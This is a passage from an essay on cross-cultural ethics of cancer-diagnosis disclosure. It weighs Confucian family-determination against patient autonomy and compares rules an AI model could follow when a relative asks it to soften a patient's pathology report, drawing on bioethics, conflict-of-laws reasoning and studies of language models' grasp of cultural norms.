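Fan later moved some way towards this in *A Confucian View of Informed Consent and the Issue of Vaccination*, which encourages patients to take part because passive patients overburden their relatives and contribute to worse decisions. He still allows doctors to hide the truth at a family's request, and to join the family in overriding a patient's refusal of treatment that doctor and family both think necessary. But he requires the doctor to speak to the patient directly if the relatives show no evident concern for the patient,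 or if their wishes plainly conflict with the patient's medical interests. Fan calls the patient's claim to the truth a "fallback right", which applies when family relationships fail. This safeguard relies on a doctor who knows the case and has met the family, so an assistant working from a photograph is badly placed to apply it.

Fan also argues that the two principles are *incommensurable*, meaning that they share no content a neutral judge could use to rank them. If so, a critic who condemns family-led disclosure for violating self-determination has assumed the principle in dispute. This is a fair warning, but it applies equally to someone who condemns patient-led disclosure for violating family harmony, and it doesn't help a family whose members hold different principles. Fan himself departs from it when he argues that the individual model misunderstands how people reason about their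 lives, because that argument is meant to persuade readers who don't already share his view. Both sides also care about the patient's welfare, so they can agree that some acts are wrong without ranking the two principles overall.

Other scholars reject family-determination on Confucian grounds. Nie points out that Confucius thought nobody could get on without truthfulness, although he also approved of a father and son who concealed each other's misconduct. Kwan, in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, argues that Confucian harmony means cooperation among people with their own moral views and does not require a family to agree. An assistant that treated family-determination as the Confucian position would be taking sides in a dispute among Confucians.

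### Sharing the burden and softening the news

A less metaphysical argument is that relatives should have a say in what happens because they share the burdens of illness, losing money, sleep and sometimes jobs. This gives the daughter a good claim to know what care her father will need, but not to control what he knows, since he bears more of the illness than she does. The argument better supports telling them together, which nearly a third of the patients in a Beijing survey cited by Nie preferred.

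Relatives also have a duty to care for one another, and defenders say doctors should let them fulfill it. Fan discusses a case from the philosopher Wenqing Zhao in which a Chinese wife hid her husband's cancer diagnosis from him. She feared the news would destroy his will to fight, and she bore the fear and stress alone. Zhao considers this courageous and loving, and reports that many people in mainland China admired her. She may deserve their admiration, but a person can act lovingly and still choose wrongly for someone else. Fan nearly concedes this when he replies that concealment was "at least theoretically possible" as the husband's best interest.

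The argument from protection therefore depends on the consequences. It holds that bad news harms sick people, that relatives should shield them from harm, and that concealment does so. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients* offers some support for the claim that bad news does harm. Uninformed Iranian patients had better emotional functioning than informed ones, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education and the site of the cancer. But the researchers also note that most Iranian patients who know their diagnosis learn it indirectly. The informed patients' lower scores may partly reflect the distress of finding out alone, a risk that concealment creates.

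Concealing an illness from a patient can do harm even if the patient never finds out. Li, Walker and Nie (2025), in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities*, interviewed 36 patients, caregivers and health workers in Tianjin and Beijing and found harms that included delayed treatment, a sense of abandonment, and patients being unable to manage their own illness properly. Sarafis, Tsounis and colleagues (2013), in *Disclosing the Truth*, add that doctors hiding a severe illness may replace intensive treatment with something milder, because strong side effects would reveal the illness.

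Li and colleagues also found that most participants, speaking as caregivers, thought that leaving matters to the family was better for patients, but wanted the information and a chance to decide when they imagined themselves as patients. A 2004 survey of 180 nurses in Shandong, which Nie cites, found the same split. Of those nurses, 92.6% would want to know about their own severe illness, but 71.6% would withhold such news from a patient. Nie applies Confucius's rule against imposing on others what you do not wish for yourself. The rule is a good test for a daughter who would be furious if her children hid a tumour from her. Some people would accept the same treatment, however, and the rule has less force against them.

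### What Mrs. Kim meant

Frank, Blackhall and colleagues later held two-hour interviews with 20 of the Los Angeles survey's 200 Korean American respondents for *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (1998). One was a 79-year-old widely quoted in bioethics as Mrs. Kim. The researchers wanted to explain an apparent contradiction in the survey results. Of the Korean Americans surveyed, 78% agreed that doctors should never stop life-sustaining machines, because there is always a chance of a miracle, but only 14% wanted resuscitation for themselves if they were in a hopeless coma.

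Mrs. Kim, whom the researchers chose as a typical respondent, held both views. She would rather die sooner than have treatment prolong her pain. But she would ask for that treatment for her husband or child, to see them "even one more day", and she expected her children to do the same for her. When the interviewer asked whether this was contradictory, she agreed but called it the right thing to do. In her survey answers, she had mixed what she wanted for herself with what she thought relatives owed one another.

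Her view on being told a diagnosis was also mixed. Seven years earlier, her children had persuaded her to have an operation, and they waited about two years to tell her that she had had early-stage cancer. She had been curious at the time, but thought they had done a good thing. Another time, a nurse told her that a growth on her eyelid was cancer, and she began putting her affairs in order before learning that the diagnosis was wrong. She concluded that sparing a patient anguish mattered more than satisfying curiosity. Yet when the interviewer asked how a doctor should raise an advance directive with her, she said he should name her disease and ask what she preferred. She was willing to discuss this because it was research and "not real life".

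Other Korean American interviewees said that dying patients often work out the truth through *nunchi*, the ability to infer what others leave unsaid, while their families continue to protect them. So a survey respondent who says doctors should not disclose a diagnosis may mean that nobody should say it aloud and still expect the patient to know.

Frank and colleagues sum up the attitude of most of their elderly Korean American respondents in an imagined statement, in which giving control to the family is "my expression of autonomy". That wording is the researchers' own, whereas Mrs. Kim spoke of duty. She may have been content partly because she was lucky. Her cancer was at an early stage, she recovered, and she trusted her children. Other interviewees were less sure that their children would support them.

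### Difference, relativism and tolerance

People often move from the fact that families like Mrs. Kim's exist to the conclusion that nobody outside should criticise them. This runs together three claims:

- *Descriptive:* societies have different norms about who should hear a diagnosis.
- *Relativist:* no such norm is correct across cultures, so each is right only for those who hold it.
- *Tolerant:* outsiders should be slow to override a local norm.

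The descriptive claim is true, but relativism does not follow from it. People have disagreed about what causes cancer, and some of them were wrong. Moral disagreement might differ from disagreement about facts, but a relativist has to argue for that, not just list customs. Nie shows how this step usually goes unnoticed. The "cultural differences" argument assumes that people ought to respect and maintain different cultural norms, adds that concealment is the Chinese norm, and concludes that Chinese doctors should conceal. The first premise is the only moral one, and it would also have protected foot-binding.

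Tolerance does not follow from the descriptive claim either, since someone who notices a difference might just as well conclude that the foreigners need correcting. Relativism doesn't justify tolerance, because if no norm holds across cultures, the norm of tolerance doesn't either, and a society whose norms favour imposing them on others would be right to do so by its own standards. The good reasons for tolerance are that outsiders easily misread a practice, as anyone who had only Mrs. Kim's survey answers would, and that they rarely have to live with the damage when they break up an arrangement a family depends on. A universalist can accept both reasons, which support being slow to intervene but weaken when a patient asks for help.

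The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin makes the universalist case in *Against Relativism* (1999). According to Nie, she argues from human rights and patients' rights that truth-telling and informed consent matter internationally, including in China. On this view, tradition alone does not justify a practice. Macklin distinguishes universal principles from absolute rules. A principle such as respect for persons can hold everywhere while the acts that satisfy it vary. For example, a doctor might respect one patient by explaining everything and another by speaking to her son at her request.

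In his 1997 article, Fan replies to this kind of universalism by denying that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy are local versions of one abstract principle. Behind this is a serious objection that "respect persons" may be too vague to decide anything. Once a philosopher has made it precise enough to require telling the father, it may have become the individualist principle that Fan rejects. Tan and Neo (2026), in *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect for Autonomy*, answer that family-based decisions are compatible with a general principle of respect for autonomy, once people specify what it requires in a given setting.

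That answer justifies letting a family decide when the patient wants them to, but not when they decide regardless of her wishes. So a modest universalism still holds. Relatives are wrong to keep concealing cancer from a competent man who has repeatedly asked for the truth, unless they can show that something more serious than custom is at stake. This does not mean that every patient must hear every diagnosis.

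### Relational autonomy

*Relational autonomy*, a middle position, holds that people learn to choose, and go on choosing, through their relationships, so a decision can be one's own without being made alone. On this view, the test is whether those relationships help the patient form and express a view or stop him from doing so. A daughter supports her father's autonomy when she asks him how much he would like to hear. If she orders a misleading translation without asking him, she is replacing his judgment with hers, even if she means well.

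Scholars have defended versions of this view from within Chinese traditions. *Re-envisioning Autonomy from a Confucian Viewpoint*, also by Tan and Neo, describes Confucian autonomy as "selves-rule" and recommends considering the consent of both patient and family. *對自主的再思考* ("Rethinking Autonomy"), an article from Taiwan, argues that replacing self-determination with family-determination still assumes a false choice between patient and family. Its author, who reviews living organ donations for a hospital ethics committee, also warns that too much deference to patriarchal authority can expose patients to pressure and harm.

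Relational autonomy runs into difficulty when the father still disagrees with his children after everyone has talked. If his view then prevails, relational autonomy is self-determination with more help in reaching a decision. If theirs can prevail, its defenders must explain why the result still counts as his autonomy, and it is hard to see how they could. Relational autonomy is therefore more useful as advice on how to reach a decision than as a rule for settling a disagreement that remains.

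### Who speaks for the family

According to Li and colleagues, one relative, or sometimes two or three, usually speaks to the doctor for the whole family and passes on what the doctor says. They report that this approach is more common when the patient is old, female or gravely ill. Patients with little power at home may therefore be the most likely to lose control of their medical news as well. Fan himself leaves open whether families treat a patient differently if the patient is the head of the household or a woman.

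Relatives who provide care do not always have the authority to make decisions. When Mrs. Kim first noticed symptoms, she told her youngest daughter-in-law. But when the interviewer asked who should decide if she were unconscious, she followed custom and named her sons. If relatives earn a say by providing care, the daughter-in-law had a strong claim. The Toronto family could face a similar problem, because the daughter looks after her father while her brother may expect to decide as the son.

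Open disagreement can also bring shame on a family. Fan explains that in Confucian culture relatives should reach one decision, and that others despise a family that can't. He offers this as a reason to expect agreement, but it is also a reason to doubt that the agreement is sincere, because a daughter-in-law or grandson who thinks the patient should know may stay silent to avoid the shame. Some relatives do tell the patient. Nie recalls a friend, a psychiatrist in his twenties, who told his dying father in the late 1980s that he had lung cancer. The father's doctors and nurses never told him.

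Defenders of family-led disclosure have proposed remedies. The Taiwanese philosopher Shui Chuen Lee wants medical staff to hold family meetings, where they can hear disagreements and watch for manipulation. This helps only if the quieter relatives attend and feel able to talk. Kwan would give patients a right to self-determination, so that they can rely on their families but withdraw if the relationship turns destructive. That seems the better protection, since people in good families lose little by having a right they never use. An assistant that hears from only one relative can't hold a family meeting, so it should treat "we have all agreed" as one person's report.

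### When acceptance is the patient's own choice

Many people prefer to leave decisions to others, and not only in East Asia. Frank and colleagues mention a study of 38 elderly Canadians, nearly all white Anglo-Saxons, in which 11 preferred to delegate end-of-life decisions. Few people would think a retired Toronto teacher had lost her autonomy because she said, "Talk to my husband," and a Korean grandmother who says the same thing deserves the same respect.

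Fan argues that accepting family authority can meet the ordinary Western test of autonomy. According to the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, an autonomous choice is intentional, made with understanding and free from controlling influences. Fan claims that people in the Confucian tradition have accepted the family's authority in this way. But a tradition can't consent for its members, so whether the father has accepted the arrangement depends on what he has said and done. His upbringing in Nanjing can at most suggest that he has.

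A patient can meet the condition of understanding even though he is agreeing not to know something, because he can understand what kind of information he is giving up. If he knows that the tests may show a serious illness, that his daughter will hear the result and that she may not tell him all of it, he knows enough to make a real choice. He cannot make that choice if he believes he is having a routine check-up.

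Freedom from control is harder to judge. A patient's choice to defer to his family is doubtful if he depends on his children for money and housing and fears losing their help, or if he has never seen anyone in his position refuse. Fan's book cites false consciousness and belief in oppressive norms as reasons not to take a choice the patient makes alone at face value. The same worry applies when a woman says that her husband should hear her results for her. But hardly anyone could prove perfect independence, so it would be unfair to demand that proof only from people who defer to their families. A reasonable test is whether the patient could have said no without losing care or affection, and whether he can still change his mind.

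Mrs. Kim approved of her children's secrecy only afterward, so her approval was not consent to it. It is much better evidence of what she would want next time, because by then she had experienced both concealment and disclosure. Her wish could still change, and so could the Toronto father's. Whatever he may once have left to his children, he gives good evidence that he now wants to know when he picks up the tablet and asks what his report says.

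## Rules for deciding whose norms apply

The assistant also has to act before the father asks anything, when it has only his daughter's request and two conflicting norms. A developer needs a rule for choosing between them.

An assistant could plausibly follow any of seven rules: one worldwide standard, the norms of the user's culture, the norms of the patient's culture, the norms of the place of care, this family's established practice, the patient's own wish about how to be informed, or whichever norm discloses least. Under all seven, it may explain the report to the daughter. The rules differ on the softened translation, the copy for her brother and the answer to her father.

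The table simplifies local norms to patient-led disclosure in Toronto and family-led disclosure in Nanjing. It also assumes that a developer who sets one worldwide standard chooses patient-led disclosure.

| Rule | What the assistant must know | Translation without "cancer" | Copy for the brother | Father asks what the report says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worldwide standard | Who the patient is | Decline | Wait for the father's agreement | Tell him |
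| User's culture | The culture of whoever is typing | Decline | Wait for the father's agreement | Leave it to his children |
| Patient's culture | The father's culture | Write it | Send it | Leave it to his children |
| Place of care | Where the hospital is | Decline | Wait for the father's agreement | Tell him |
| Family's practice | How this family has handled such news | No answer without a precedent | No answer without a precedent | No answer without a precedent |
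| Patient's own wish | What the father has said about being told | Write it only if he has asked to be spared | Send it only if he has agreed | Tell him as much as he wants |
| Least disclosure | What both norms allow | Write it | Wait for the father's agreement | Leave it to his children |

### One standard, or the hospital's

A single standard gives every family the same answer, whatever its members prefer. Users can learn the standard in advance, and nobody can change the answer by claiming a custom. But somebody has to choose the standard, and *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) observes that attempts to build contextual integrity into language models have tended to fix the norms beforehand. A patient-led standard chosen this way would be wrong for a man who wants his children to handle the news, while a family-led one would be wrong for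 anyone, in any country, who doesn't want that.

The assistant could follow the norms of the hospital treating the father, which is easy to identify because a pathology report usually shows its address. The father would also hear the same thing from the tablet as from his surgeon. In North America, this rule would probably exclude the softened translation. Searight and Gafford (2005), in *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life*, advise American family doctors to use trained interpreters instead of relatives and to request a word-for-word translation, and note that relatives sometimes deliberately leave out the diagnosis.

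But this rule makes the answer depend on where the father happened to fall ill. If doctors had found the tumour while he was visiting his son in Nanjing, he would have received the softened translation. An assistant that copied local practice would not help a woman in Jiangsu who wanted to know her diagnosis, although one that followed the Civil Code might. The rule also gives no single answer when a patient sends her scans to a specialist abroad, because she then has two places of care.

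### The user's culture or the patient's

Following the user's culture has an odd result in the invented case, because the assistant would help neither the daughter conceal the diagnosis nor her father learn it. The daughter grew up in Toronto, and the softened translation conflicts with that city's norms, so the assistant would decline to write it. When her father then picked up the tablet, the assistant would follow the norms of Nanjing and refer him to his children. The rule may seem a natural extension of adapting language and manners to the user, which people expect an assistant to do.

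People in a user's culture may not share one view. In *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), people in five countries chose between following a local norm and allowing a personal preference. Participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations in their own culture. The situations involved matters such as dining and dress rather than diagnoses, but the finding suggests that insiders often disagree about a custom that looks settled from outside.

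Following the patient's culture at least focuses on the person who is ill, who may regard a familiar norm as fair. In the invented case, the assistant would write the softened translation, send the copy and leave his children to answer the father's question. This result assumes that "the norm in Nanjing" means what families there usually do. If it means what Chinese patients say they want, the assistant should tell him. *Breaking Bad News in Ethnic Settings* found a similar split in northern Sri Lanka, where 95% of patients wanted staff to tell them directly that they had cancer, but only 45% of relatives wanted staff to do so. An assistant asking about the norm there would get different answers from patients and their families.

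### The family's practice or the patient's wish

A narrower rule is to follow what this family has done before. Suppose the father's wife had cancer years ago, and he and the children kept it from her until she was home from hospital. The assistant would then help the daughter do the same for him. This rule avoids guessing from ethnicity and may come close to the norm the family actually follows. But the assistant rarely knows a family's history, and what it knows usually comes from one relative.

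A family's precedent can mislead even when it is reported accurately. *Cultural context in medical ethics* (Powell, 2006) describes what Michael Fetters called the "cancer disclosure paradox". In surveys from the 1990s, many Japanese people wanted to be told if they had cancer but would not want a relative with cancer to be told. A man who hid his wife's cancer from her may therefore expect the truth about his own. A precedent can also reflect who had power in the family. One relative whom Hu and colleagues interviewed in Jiangsu had wanted to tell their mother her diagnosis gradually, but their father would not allow it. If someone else in that family fell ill, the father's decision would count as the family's practice.

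The patient's own wish can settle the translation directly, and the other rules are mostly attempts to estimate that wish. The copy depends on a separate wish, since a man may not want to hear the details himself and still not want his son to have them. If nobody has asked him, the assistant needs a way to find out what he wants and something to do in the meantime.

### Whichever norm discloses least

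If the assistant applies the rule of disclosing least to each decision in turn, only the daughter will know the diagnosis. The rule looks cautious because she can tell her father tomorrow but can't take the news back. But under it, the father won't learn the diagnosis from the translation or the tablet, and his son won't receive the copy, because the father hasn't agreed to that and can't meaningfully agree to share a diagnosis he doesn't know about. Neither society would recommend this outcome, since the father would have heard under Toronto's norms and the son under Nanjing's.

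Delay can also do permanent harm. Powell recounts a Japanese case from 1983 in which a doctor diagnosed cancer but told the patient, a nurse, that she had gallstones and needed surgery. She did not follow up for six months. By then the cancer was inoperable, and she died several months later. Japan's Supreme Court accepted the decision to conceal the cancer, but urged doctors to choose false diagnoses that sound as urgent as the true ones. A few months may also matter for the Toronto father's disease, and a reassuring translation could lead him to postpone treatment.

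### Comparing the rules by four tests

A developer can judge each rule by asking whether the assistant can know the facts the rule depends on, who is harmed when the rule gives the wrong answer, whether someone could abuse the rule by claiming to belong to a culture, and whether the rule protects a member who disagrees with the group.

The facts needed to apply each rule are easiest to establish for a worldwide standard and the place of care. They are hardest to establish for the two rules based on culture, because knowing where someone comes from does not reveal what they think. Even doctors can misjudge their patients' wishes. In a survey reported in *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, one patient (0.3%) would have left a cancer diagnosis to the family, while 13.6% of physicians believed that their patients preferred this. The percentages are for different groups,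 so 13.6% is not an error rate, but it suggests that some doctors overestimate how many patients want to leave the diagnosis to their families.

Whichever rule the assistant follows, most errors harm the father. If it follows the user's culture, it relies on the daughter for the facts, and he suffers for her mistakes. Following his own wish at least lets him correct a mistake by changing his answer. A worldwide standard produces more errors for some groups than for others. In the Los Angeles survey, Korean Americans were a quarter of the sample but would have suffered nearly half of the errors from telling everyone.

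Relatives can easily make claims about culture that are hard to check. *Negotiating a Request for Nondisclosure* describes a family who asked a doctor not to tell a patient that her cancer had spread, explaining that "this is how the doctors do things in Greece". The family seemed to be acting in her interest, but a husband who wanted to hide his wife's results for selfish reasons could say the same thing, and an assistant could not tell the difference. A lie about what the patient wants is easier to expose because she can contradict it, whereas she cannot disprove a claim about how things are done in Greece.

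Rules that follow a group's norm give the least protection to someone who rejects it. A worldwide patient-led standard helps a man in Nanjing who wants to know his diagnosis, but if the developer applies it rigidly, it fails a man in Toronto who would rather let his children handle everything. Following the patient's wish serves both men, though it gives no special weight to a relative who disagrees with the patient.

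Following the patient's own wish therefore seems the best of the seven rules. Culture and family history may still give reasons to ask the patient and suggest how to ask, while the law where the patient is treated limits what a hospital or company may do with the answer. If the father's wish is unknown, his daughter can put off the softened translation and the copy until she has asked him. If he asks about the report himself, his question is the best available evidence of what he wants.

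### Offering truth

Doctors already have a method for finding out what a patient wants, which the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman described in *Offering Truth* (1993). It addresses cancer patients whose families want doctors to keep the diagnosis from them. The doctor asks the patient how much she wants to know, without first announcing the diagnosis or promising to conceal it. She may ask to hear everything, hear only a little, or leave the matter to her relatives. A genuine offer is enough to respect her right to the truth, whatever she answers.

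Searight and Gafford suggest wording for such an offer. The doctor mentions that some people want to know everything about their condition and others do not, and asks what the patient prefers. If the patient wants the doctor to talk to her son, the doctor asks whether she would like to be present and tells her she can change her mind and ask questions at any time.

In *Minority Patients Need Culture Brokers*, McLean and Graham propose a shorter question: "Who do you want me to talk to about your diagnosis?" Of the 66 Latino adults in their focus groups in San Jose, California, over 75% wanted the doctor to discuss their diagnosis with a relative and not with them. In Los Angeles, most of Blackhall's Mexican American respondents thought the doctor should tell the patient. The two studies asked different people different questions, but a doctor who relied on either result instead of asking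 would misjudge many patients.

The best time to ask patients what they want to know, and whom they want told, is before anyone has the result. The American Medical Association's *Withholding information from patients* (2022) recommends this, and adds that doctors should honour a request not to know, or to inform a chosen relative instead, if it appears genuine. I.M. Matters (2008) makes the same point about a patient whose sons insisted that her doctor not tell her the diagnosis. If the doctor had asked her at the outset and she had wanted to know, the doctor would have owed her the truth. If she had preferred her sons to handle the information, their request would have carried some weight.

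Relatives often make their request before anyone has asked the patient. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a clinical article, advises doctors in this situation to express respect for the family's values while explaining that the medical team will not lie, and then to ask the patient whether she wants information directly or through her family. An assistant could take a similar approach with the Toronto daughter and help her work out how to ask her father.

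Patients do not always know how much they want to be told. Back and Arnold (2006) describe a doctor who asked two patients how much they wanted to know about their prognosis. A 44-year-old man with lymphoma did not want to talk about it at all, and a doctor can follow that answer. A 68-year-old woman with breast cancer was worried about both knowing and not knowing, and asked the doctor what she should do. The doctor has to talk with her longer about how much she wants to know.

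### Does asking assume an individualist norm?

Powell objects that asking patients what they want to know depends on a Western belief in the benefits of frank discussion. Where people assume that many important things must go unspoken, asking "may itself be an affront". When Emperor Hirohito fell ill with cancer in 1988, nobody explicitly told him the diagnosis. People widely assume that he eventually worked it out from his treatment and how others reacted. Powell suggests that his doctors relied on *ishin denshin*, a Japanese term for communication without words, which lets people selectively avoid painful information.

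The usual reply is that offering truth does not rule out family-led disclosure, because the patient can choose it when asked. If the father says, "Talk to my daughter," the family can proceed much as it would have in Nanjing, now with his approval. Many people in the San Jose groups would presumably answer this way.

But asking the father whether his children should decide still isn't neutral, because it treats him as the source of their authority and as someone who can take it back. In Fan's account, relatives have authority because they are family, not because the patient has delegated it to them. Supporters of offering truth should admit that they are making an individualist assumption. That assumption changes the outcome mainly when the patient and his relatives want different things, which is when a family's claim to overrule a competent adult is weakest.

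### When the question itself alarms the patient

Asking a patient how much he wants to know may hurt a family even when its members agree about everything. If a daughter who has never discussed medical news with her father asks him this the day after his biopsy result arrives, he will probably guess that the result is bad.

How much a patient can infer from the question depends on which other patients doctors ask. Let *q* be the probability of a serious result before anyone asks, and *r* the share of patients with harmless results whom doctors ask. If doctors ask every patient with a serious result, a patient who hears the question should estimate the probability of a serious result as *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*). If *q* is 10% and doctors ask everybody, the probability stays at 10%. It rises to 18% if they ask only half of the patients with harmless results, and to 100% if they ask none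 of them.

Clinics can therefore avoid much of the alarm by asking everyone before their tests. An assistant could also raise the subject early, for example when a user first uploads a relative's appointment letter. It is too late for that in the Toronto case, but the daughter can still ask her father indirectly. One of the relatives in Jiangsu first asked their mother, as a hypothetical, whether she could accept it if life might not be long. She joked that of course she could, since otherwise the earth would be unlivable, and her child then told her the diagnosis step by step. An assistant can help the daughter think of a question that suits her father, but she is better placed to ask it because she can see how he reacts and stop.

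The objection still applies to a patient who would be frightened by even an indirect question. Powell accepts that withholding information can be ethical, but only if the doctor intends to benefit the patient, and the patient also sees the practice as beneficial and at least tacitly agrees to it in this instance. A daughter who has lived with her father for years may recognise his tacit agreement, but she may also be wrong, and an assistant that hears only from her cannot check. The assistant can leave her free to say nothing for now, but it should not treat her judgment of what her father wants as his consent to a misleading translation.

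Even a patient who demands the truth may react badly to it. Powell retells a case described by the Japanese surgeon Fumio Yamazaki, an advocate of disclosure. An elderly woman in severe pain repeatedly demanded her diagnosis, and he told her without using the word "cancer" while her daughter-in-law comforted her. She did not speak to the staff for 24 hours, and her eldest son attacked Yamazaki for breaking a promise to the family. Yamazaki did not know whether the truth had shocked her or she was enraged that people she trusted had betrayed her. If she was enraged, hiding the diagnosis earlier caused at least part of the harm.

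### What private international law offers

Courts face a similar choice when a dispute involves more than one country. *Private international law*, also called conflict of laws, determines which country's courts may hear the case and which country's law they should apply. It relies on *connecting factors*, facts that tie a person or event to a legal system, such as nationality or habitual residence. An assistant's rules would use the user's culture, the patient's culture and the place of care in the same way.

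An international convention of 2000 on adults who cannot protect their own interests combines several of these factors (reproduced in the European Commission's *Convention on the International Protection of Adults*, 2023). The authorities where the adult habitually lives normally take charge and apply their own law. But an adult who appoints a representative in advance can state in writing that the representative's powers will be governed by the law of a country where the adult is a national or used to live. Under such a rule, a man who had moved from Nanjing to Toronto could choose Chinese law. Local rules that are mandatory in all cases would still apply, and a court could refuse to apply the chosen law if the result would be "manifestly contrary to public policy".

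The convention doesn't cover the father because he can decide for himself, but a developer could borrow its structure. The norms of the place where the patient lives would apply by default, and the patient could expressly choose different ones, within a few basic limits.

Knop, Michaels and Riles argue in *From Multiculturalism to Technique* (2012) that this style of reasoning can help with cultural disputes more generally. Their example is a hypothetical lawsuit in California between a Japanese father and daughter over company shares. They stress that a court with the power to decide a case can still apply another community's law. Likewise, an American company controls what its assistant does in Toronto, but it does not have to impose American norms there.

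Judges can also divide a case into separate issues and apply a different law to each, so they don't have to decide which culture is better overall. An assistant could likewise apply one norm to the brother's copy and another to the father's question. A developer should be careful with this, because combining parts of two systems can produce a result that neither system would allow, as happens under least disclosure.

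Sometimes a conflict disappears when the judge considers how the people involved see the matter. In the hypothetical lawsuit, the father and daughter both see the gift of shares as a way to strengthen her position, so the court does not need to decide whether such gifts are generally exploitative. Similarly, if the Toronto father would be happy for his son to see the report, nobody has to settle who, in principle, controls a diagnosis.

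The public policy exception lets a court decline to apply a foreign rule in the rare cases where applying it would violate core values of the court's own community. The judge doesn't have to claim that the rule is wrong everywhere. An assistant might similarly respect family-led arrangements that the patient has accepted, but refuse to give a false answer to a patient who asks for his diagnosis.

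### Where the analogy breaks

A court hears both sides, so in the lawsuit that Knop and colleagues imagine, each party can call experts on Japanese law, and the daughter can challenge her father's account of Japanese custom. The assistant hears only the Toronto daughter's account, and her father may not know that there is anything to dispute. Under the convention, a country may refuse to recognise another country's protective measure if the case was not urgent and the authorities denied the adult a fair chance to be heard. Most requests to conceal a diagnosis would fail that test, because the family has not consulted the patient.

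Courts can also consult statutes and past judgments, but Knop and colleagues say three experts will probably still give three answers. A family's customs have no official text, and nobody's culture is registered the way their nationality or address is.

Anyone who applies another community's rules is still responsible for the result. Knop and colleagues acknowledge that conflict of laws arguably helped to uphold slavery and tolerate Nazi laws, because courts treated the rules of different states as equivalent. A developer could make a similar mistake if its assistant withheld a diagnosis from a woman merely because the rules classified her as belonging to a family-led culture.

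The idea of public policy is the hardest to transfer. A Canadian judge who refuses to apply a foreign rule acts for a political community that can change its own laws, whereas a company that refuses to let its assistant deceive patients applies its own values to people in many countries who had no vote on them. The refusal may still be right, but the company should publish it as its own commitment and give reasons that a family in Nanjing could examine and dispute.

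## What current AI models know and do

An assistant that followed the norms of the user's or the patient's culture would need to know what people in many societies expect. One that followed the patient's own wishes would need to track whose information it holds and who may receive it. Researchers have tested AI models on both abilities, though mostly with subjects other than family health.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

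*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' estimates of social norms with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey combined 15 kinds of behaviour with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, and participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was from −2.5 to +2.5. Each model estimated the average rating for a given society and scenario. The scenarios concern everyday conduct, not health privacy, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models can estimate norms about who should hear a diagnosis.

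For each scenario, the researchers compared how much the ratings varied between societies in the survey with how much they varied in the model's estimates. They also calculated the correlation between the survey averages and the estimates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Model | Variation between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation with the survey | Named society closest to the model's answers when no society is named |
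|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | United States |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | United States |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | Australia |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | United States |

Compared with the survey, all four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Even a correlation of .33 means the estimates account for only about 11% of the variation between societies. Correcting for sampling error raised the correlations only slightly, to between .26 and .40.

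The models were much better at ranking the 150 scenarios within a single society, where their estimates correlated with the survey results at .83 to .87. Much of what is rude in one country is rude in most others, so a model can give many correct answers about China with little information specific to China.

Accuracy also depended on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation with the survey averaged .62 for kissing on the mouth but only .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences when some of them find the behaviour vulgar. By the same reasoning, models might do fairly well on cancer disclosure, because researchers have written about cultural differences in it for decades. But much of that writing describes what doctors did in the 1990s, and most of the models were bad at telling past norms from present ones. When Eriksson and colleagues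 also asked the models for ratings from twenty years earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, but the other three models did so for only 46% to 52%. Guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%.

Asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by .04 to .12, in a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The largest change was in how much the estimates varied between societies. For Claude Opus 4.6, this variation doubled from 41% to 82% of the variation in the survey, but the correlation rose only from .24 to .29. A model that answers in Chinese may therefore describe more distinctive norms without being much more accurate.

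Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a useful comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the difference the survey found between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic. On a measure where 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, the best result was 0.10.

When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, the United States came second after Australia. The models' answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. When ranked by how closely their actual survey answers matched the models' answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. An assistant that receives no information about culture may therefore rely on its own estimate of American norms, which is partly wrong even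 for Americans.

The survey used as the standard of comparison provides little evidence about men of the Toronto father's age, because on average 70% of each society's participants were students and the average age was 28. The models tested are also no longer the latest. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to help review drafts of the paper, but did not test them.

### What a smart speaker should say in company

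Knowing a privacy norm helps an assistant little if it ignores who is listening. In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, Warin, Tang and colleagues surveyed 944 smart speaker owners in Germany and Singapore in 2025. Each participant named a partner, a friend, a coworker and a boss, then imagined being alone or with one of them and chose among three statements the speaker could make, each revealing a different amount of information. For example, after a request to transfer the children's allowance, the speaker could confirm the transfer, give the amount, or give the amount and read out the account numbers.

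The researchers reported the effects as odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means people were less willing to have the speaker give details than in the comparison case.

| Factor | Compared with | Odds ratio for a more detailed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Bus times | 0.20 |
| Money | Bus times | 0.15 |
| Social plans and messages | Bus times | 0.15 |
| Friend listening | Partner listening | 0.92 (not significant) |
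| Coworker listening | Partner listening | 0.83 |
| Boss listening | Partner listening | 0.70 |
| Each unit of closeness to the listener | One unit less | 1.26 |
| Living in Singapore | Living in Germany | 1.25 |

The subject mattered far more than the country. Friends and partners did not differ significantly after the researchers accounted for how close the participant felt to each, but people were more guarded with a boss, even one they felt close to. An assistant told only that a listener is "family" would therefore lack important information about closeness, since someone can be close to one brother and hardly speak to another.

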